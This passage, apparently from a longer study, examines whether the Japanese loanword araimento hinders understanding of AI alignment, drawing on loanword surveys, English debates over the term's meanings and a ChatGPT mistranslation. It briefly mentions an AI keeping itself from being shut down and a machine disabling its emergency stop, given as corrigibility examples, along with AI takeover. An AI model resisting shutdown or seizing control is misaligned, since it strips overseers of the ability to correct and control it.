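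Loanwords in general still cause trouble. Asahi (2026), in *外来語に関する意識調査（2025年2月調査）報告書* ("Report on the February 2025 survey of attitudes to loanwords"), reports a postal survey of 3,000 people aged 15 and over. Of the 1,092 who replied, 81.6% said that not understanding a loanword had sometimes or often caused them difficulty. Computing was the hardest field, with 75.2% finding its loanwords difficult, compared with 70.1% for politics and economics and 42.2% for medicine and welfare. The figure for computing was similar among university graduates, at 74.1%.

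Only 60.0% of respondents asked for clearer replacements for computing loanwords, so at least 15% found these words hard but did not ask for replacements. When the survey asked about the drawbacks of loanwords in general, 47.7% chose misunderstanding and 15.8% chose the impression that the speaker was trying to confuse people or fob them off. These answers can't show whether the cassette effect exists, because people who wrongly think they understand a word don't know they have a misunderstanding to report.

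The Agency for Cultural Affairs' regular national poll on the Japanese language has mostly asked about things other than comprehension. Tanaka and colleagues compare its 2000 and 2016 polls, in which people chose between a loanword and an older equivalent. The share who mainly used スーツ (sūtsu, "suit") instead of 背広 (sebiro, "business suit") rose from 52.8% to 68.2%, but トータル (tōtaru, "total") stayed at about 13%. These answers show which words people prefer, and they presumably understood both. The fiscal 2024 poll included the spelling of loanwords, according to the education ministry's December 2025 bulletin, but that topic doesn't test comprehension either.

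*新型コロナウイルス感染症の関連用語に対する社会的許容度* ("Social acceptability of terms related to COVID-19"), by Yokoyama, Aizawa, Tanaka and colleagues, uses the agency's data to compare how acceptable people found pandemic terms in different scripts in 2021. In a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a given answer vary with characteristics such as age, acceptance of katakana words varied significantly with age and sex, but acceptance of four-character kanji terms did not vary significantly with either. Kanji terms may therefore divide the public less, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups agreed. People can also accept a word without understanding it.

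### From everyday words to specialist terms

Most Japanese adults probably could not explain *araimento* in the AI sense, because it is an opaque computing loanword for an abstract idea. NINJAL's surveys support this inference, but the same methods would be a poor way to measure how well people understand the term.

A mechanic who aligns wheels could truthfully say he had heard and understood *araimento*. The interviewers of 2002–04 would have counted him as knowing the word, even if he had never heard of AI alignment. The question from 2023 would avoid this mistake, but its wording must include a Japanese equivalent, and Japanese writers have not agreed on one. A researcher who asked whether *araimento* can mean *chōsei* ("adjustment") would teach every respondent one disputed interpretation.

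The surveys also cover a different readership. NINJAL chose words from public documents because every citizen may need to understand such documents. Someone who reads about alignment on a programmers' website has chosen the subject and may already know English terms such as "reward function". NINJAL itself treats specialist terms differently. It recommends replacing スタンス (sutansu, "stance") with 立場 (tachiba, "position") in general use, but says the sporting sense, how a player stands, needs only an explanation, and only when the audience may include people who don't follow sport. By the same reasoning, researchers could keep *araimento* among themselves and explain it to everyone else.

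### Did readers see only ethics?

There is much less evidence on whether readers took "alignment" for an ethical slogan. The communications ministry's table can't show how anyone read a Japanese term, because the ministry's officials were working from the English text of the Asilomar principles.

*The ABCs of AI Alignment*, the beginner's guide on Zenn, is a small counterexample. It uses the opaque loanword but calls the field a technology and a research area. It covers interpretability, formal verification and the problem of keeping an AI system from preventing its own shutdown. It also says that alignment involves the values of society and isn't merely a technical issue. The writer evidently understood that there was a technical problem and combined it with the ethical one, as many English-speaking writers do.

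The guide does make technical mistakes. For example, it calls a forced smile like the one in Bostrom's example a failure of inner alignment. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definitions, it would normally be a failure of outer alignment, because the goal is badly specified. Both Japanese terms begin with everyday words, for "inner" and "outer", so an unfamiliar prefix can't have caused this mistake. The guide shows how one writer understood alignment, but not what its readers learned.

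Some Japanese researchers also use a broad definition on purpose. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) defines alignment narrowly as making today's systems follow the intentions and values of developers and users while preventing harm, and gives a broad sense that extends to a harmonious society of people, AI and future AGI. Takahashi's slides also list technical topics such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, so he had clearly not mistaken the field for ethics. A survey that counted every mention of harmony as a misunderstanding would therefore misclassify him.

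### The same confusion in English

English speakers also confuse the technical aim with the moral one, although "alignment" is an English word. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, Roko reports running some Twitter polls in which people split about evenly on whether "alignment" means aimability (making AI systems do what people intend) or goalcraft (giving them good goals). Roko adds that people hear "aligned" as just a slightly more sophisticated way of saying "good".

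The polls were informal, and people who answer questions about AI on Twitter are not typical English speakers. Still, the polls suggest that a survey of Japanese readers needs an English comparison. If half of English speakers choose the moral definition, finding that half of Japanese readers do too would be no reason to blame *araimento*. The Japanese figure would have to be clearly higher, and the two groups would need similar knowledge of AI.

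Roko also thinks that the lack of a separate word for goalcraft has drawn researchers towards aimability, where progress is easier to demonstrate. But according to the same essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had discouraged early discussion of what the world should be like after the singularity, because he expected it to turn into arguments about politics. On that account, the missing word was a result of people avoiding the subject. Similarly, writers in Japan may have lacked settled words for technical problems because few of them were discussing those problems.

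Other critics say that the English word covers too much. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, lists six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing a takeover by AI agents
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- making systems good at the tasks they are given
- protecting human agency
- teaching AI agents what people value
- ensuring good long-term results for society

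Grietzer says that mainstream AI researchers often use "alignment" to mean the third of these, task performance. Researchers worried about a takeover may dismiss such work as ordinary product improvement under a safer-sounding name. Both groups understand "alignment" as a technical problem but disagree about which one.

Some people who replied to Grietzer wanted to keep the word "alignment". One compared it to "ethics", which is a useful label even though it covers anything from rules for allocating organs to the question of whether moral claims can be true. Another wanted to add more specific terms alongside it. Japanese writers can also add such terms, as Okamoto does with *kachi araimento*.

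Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, reduce the various meanings of "AI alignment" to three main concepts. The first is that an AI system reliably does what its developers or users want. The second is that a system doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. The third is avoiding a takeover by systems that pursue undesirable goals.

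These concepts can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable and may limit misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about an AI takeover might consider dangerous without other safeguards. Jha and colleagues conclude that using a single name for them hides disagreements about values behind apparently technical language.

This is almost the reverse of the complaint about Japanese, which is that ethical language hides a technical problem. If an English word can mislead people in both directions, its effect probably depends a lot on who uses it and what else they say. A perfect Japanese translation of the word would have the same ambiguity.

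Jha and colleagues give an example from European law. The EU AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and calls for appropriate technical tools, but its auditing provisions don't distinguish between the three concepts. An official might therefore ask for a test of demographic bias when the concern was whether a model could copy itself, or the reverse. Japanese officials could make the same mistake whichever translation they used.

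None of these critics ran an experiment to test what readers understood. Jha and colleagues defend this by saying that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure confusion between them. Grietzer's essay drew on Jha's internal writings, so the two works are not independent evidence. Both show that specialists use "alignment" in incompatible ways even in English, where katakana can't be the cause.

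### A term can survive a bad translation

A Japanese translation can lose a sentence's meaning even when it renders "alignment" consistently. In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote in English that everyone agrees "we should tell" AI scientists and workers in Japan about AI alignment, and added a Japanese version by ChatGPT. ChatGPT translated the statement of agreement as 知ることは、誰もが合意しています (shiru koto wa, dare mo ga gōi shite imasu, "as for their knowing, everyone agrees").

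The Japanese translation uses the usual *AI araimento* in the right place, but it omits the recommendation to inform the scientists. A reader might even think that everyone agreed the scientists already knew.

An earlier sentence in the comment explains why some people oppose wide publicity. In English, the risk is that more people will try to be first and build AI quickly instead of safely. In the Japanese version, more people will take on risk as they try to be first, so the danger seems to fall on the competitors. A better word for "alignment" would not have helped the reader understand that the race could endanger everyone else.

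This is one comment from 2023, and translation software has improved since. Still, the comment shows that counting how often Japanese texts use *araimento* or *seigō* would reveal little about what their readers understood.

### Explanations other than wording

Japanese readers may have heard little about technical alignment because few people in Japan were working on it. In slides from June 2024, Takahashi said that long-term AI risks had received relatively little attention there, with the focus mainly on immediate risks such as bias, copyright, privacy and false information. He also said that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in the field. He announced an introductory course on alignment for 10 July and described it as the first ever in Japanese.

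If Takahashi was right about the course, beginners could not have taken one in Japanese before that summer, whatever the subject was called. He was introducing a new organization, so he had a reason to emphasize the gap it would fill. But the shortage of teaching would explain both vague articles and confused readers, even if the loanword had no effect.

The two explanations could also be connected. If the poor translation slowed the growth of an alignment community, as participants at the 2023 Tokyo conference feared, fewer people would explain the word, and it would stay obscure for longer. A survey of readers in a single year could not show whether the poor translation or the lack of researchers came first.

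The later growth of AI safety work in Japan is slight evidence that the word was not a decisive obstacle. Nearly a year and a half after asking the LessWrong question, Kadoi wrote that organizations for AI safety, alignment and governance had been founded in government, universities and industry. By then, ALIGN's members were discussing alignment and existential risk mainly in Japanese, and they still called alignment *araimento*. The loanword might still have slowed this growth. ChatGPT also made AI a much bigger public subject over the same period, so the growth doesn't show that the wording made no difference.

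Another possibility is that the arguments were too abstract. In the LessWrong discussion, a lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years said abstract arguments for AI safety were unlikely ever to gain a foothold in Japan. He thought people would respond better to a high chance of social disruption than to a very small chance of one specific catastrophe, but admitted that his claims about framing needed much more support. He also thought machine translation was making the choice between English and Japanese less important.

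Another commenter agreed and regretted that nobody he met in a weekend of conversations had operated a safety-critical system such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft. An engineer from one of those industries might understand corrigibility more easily from the example of a machine that tries to disable its emergency stop than from any of the five Japanese nouns for the concept. The same example would help most English speakers, so this doesn't depend on a national way of thinking.

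Japanese readers may also have seen no reason to care. Some Tokyo residents active in AI safety have said that Japan already had plenty of machine translation but lacked an explanation of why British and American views on AI mattered there. Someone in the LessWrong discussion also questioned whether Japan needed special attention when most recent progress seemed to come from the United States. If this was the main problem, replacing *araimento* with a clearer term would have made the articles easier to read but not persuaded anyone to read them.

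Kadoi suggests that the interest in harmony is cultural, and that science-fiction animation and an animistic, polytheistic background lead many people in Japan to ask how humanity and AGI could prosper together. This is one person's impression, and plenty of people in other countries ask the same question. But readers interested in that question could be drawn to *kyōsei* ("living together") even if they understood the technical meaning of alignment.

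### The comparison with Chinese and Korean

Comparing readers in Japan, China and Korea could help test whether katakana made the technical problem hard to see, because the usual Chinese and Korean words for alignment are native terms. If it did, readers of *duìqí* in Chinese and *jeongnyeol* in Korean should recognize the problem more often than readers of *araimento*. This comparison would need answers from readers in all three countries. IBM's more consistent use of the Chinese and Korean words is evidence only about translators.

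Even with those answers, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the word. China has several leading developers of AI models and a much larger AI research community than Japan, so its readers may see more technical writing about AI. English teaching in schools, government policy and news coverage also differ between the three countries. Any of these could affect the answers as much as the translation does.

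The Korean term also differs from its Japanese counterpart, *seiretsu*, because Koreans normally write *jeongnyeol* in hangul, an alphabet that shows the word's sound but not the Chinese characters behind it. Korean readers recognize a familiar word, but Japanese readers of *seiretsu* also see a separate meaning in each character. Korean is therefore a poor guide to how a kanji term would work in Japanese.

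Comparing Japanese readers with one another would avoid most of these problems. The experiment with *araimento*, *seigō* and a plain phrase would need about 1,170 people, only slightly more than the number who answered NINJAL's 2025 survey. Every group would read the same article in the same country, so a clear difference in their answers would be much easier to attribute to the wording.
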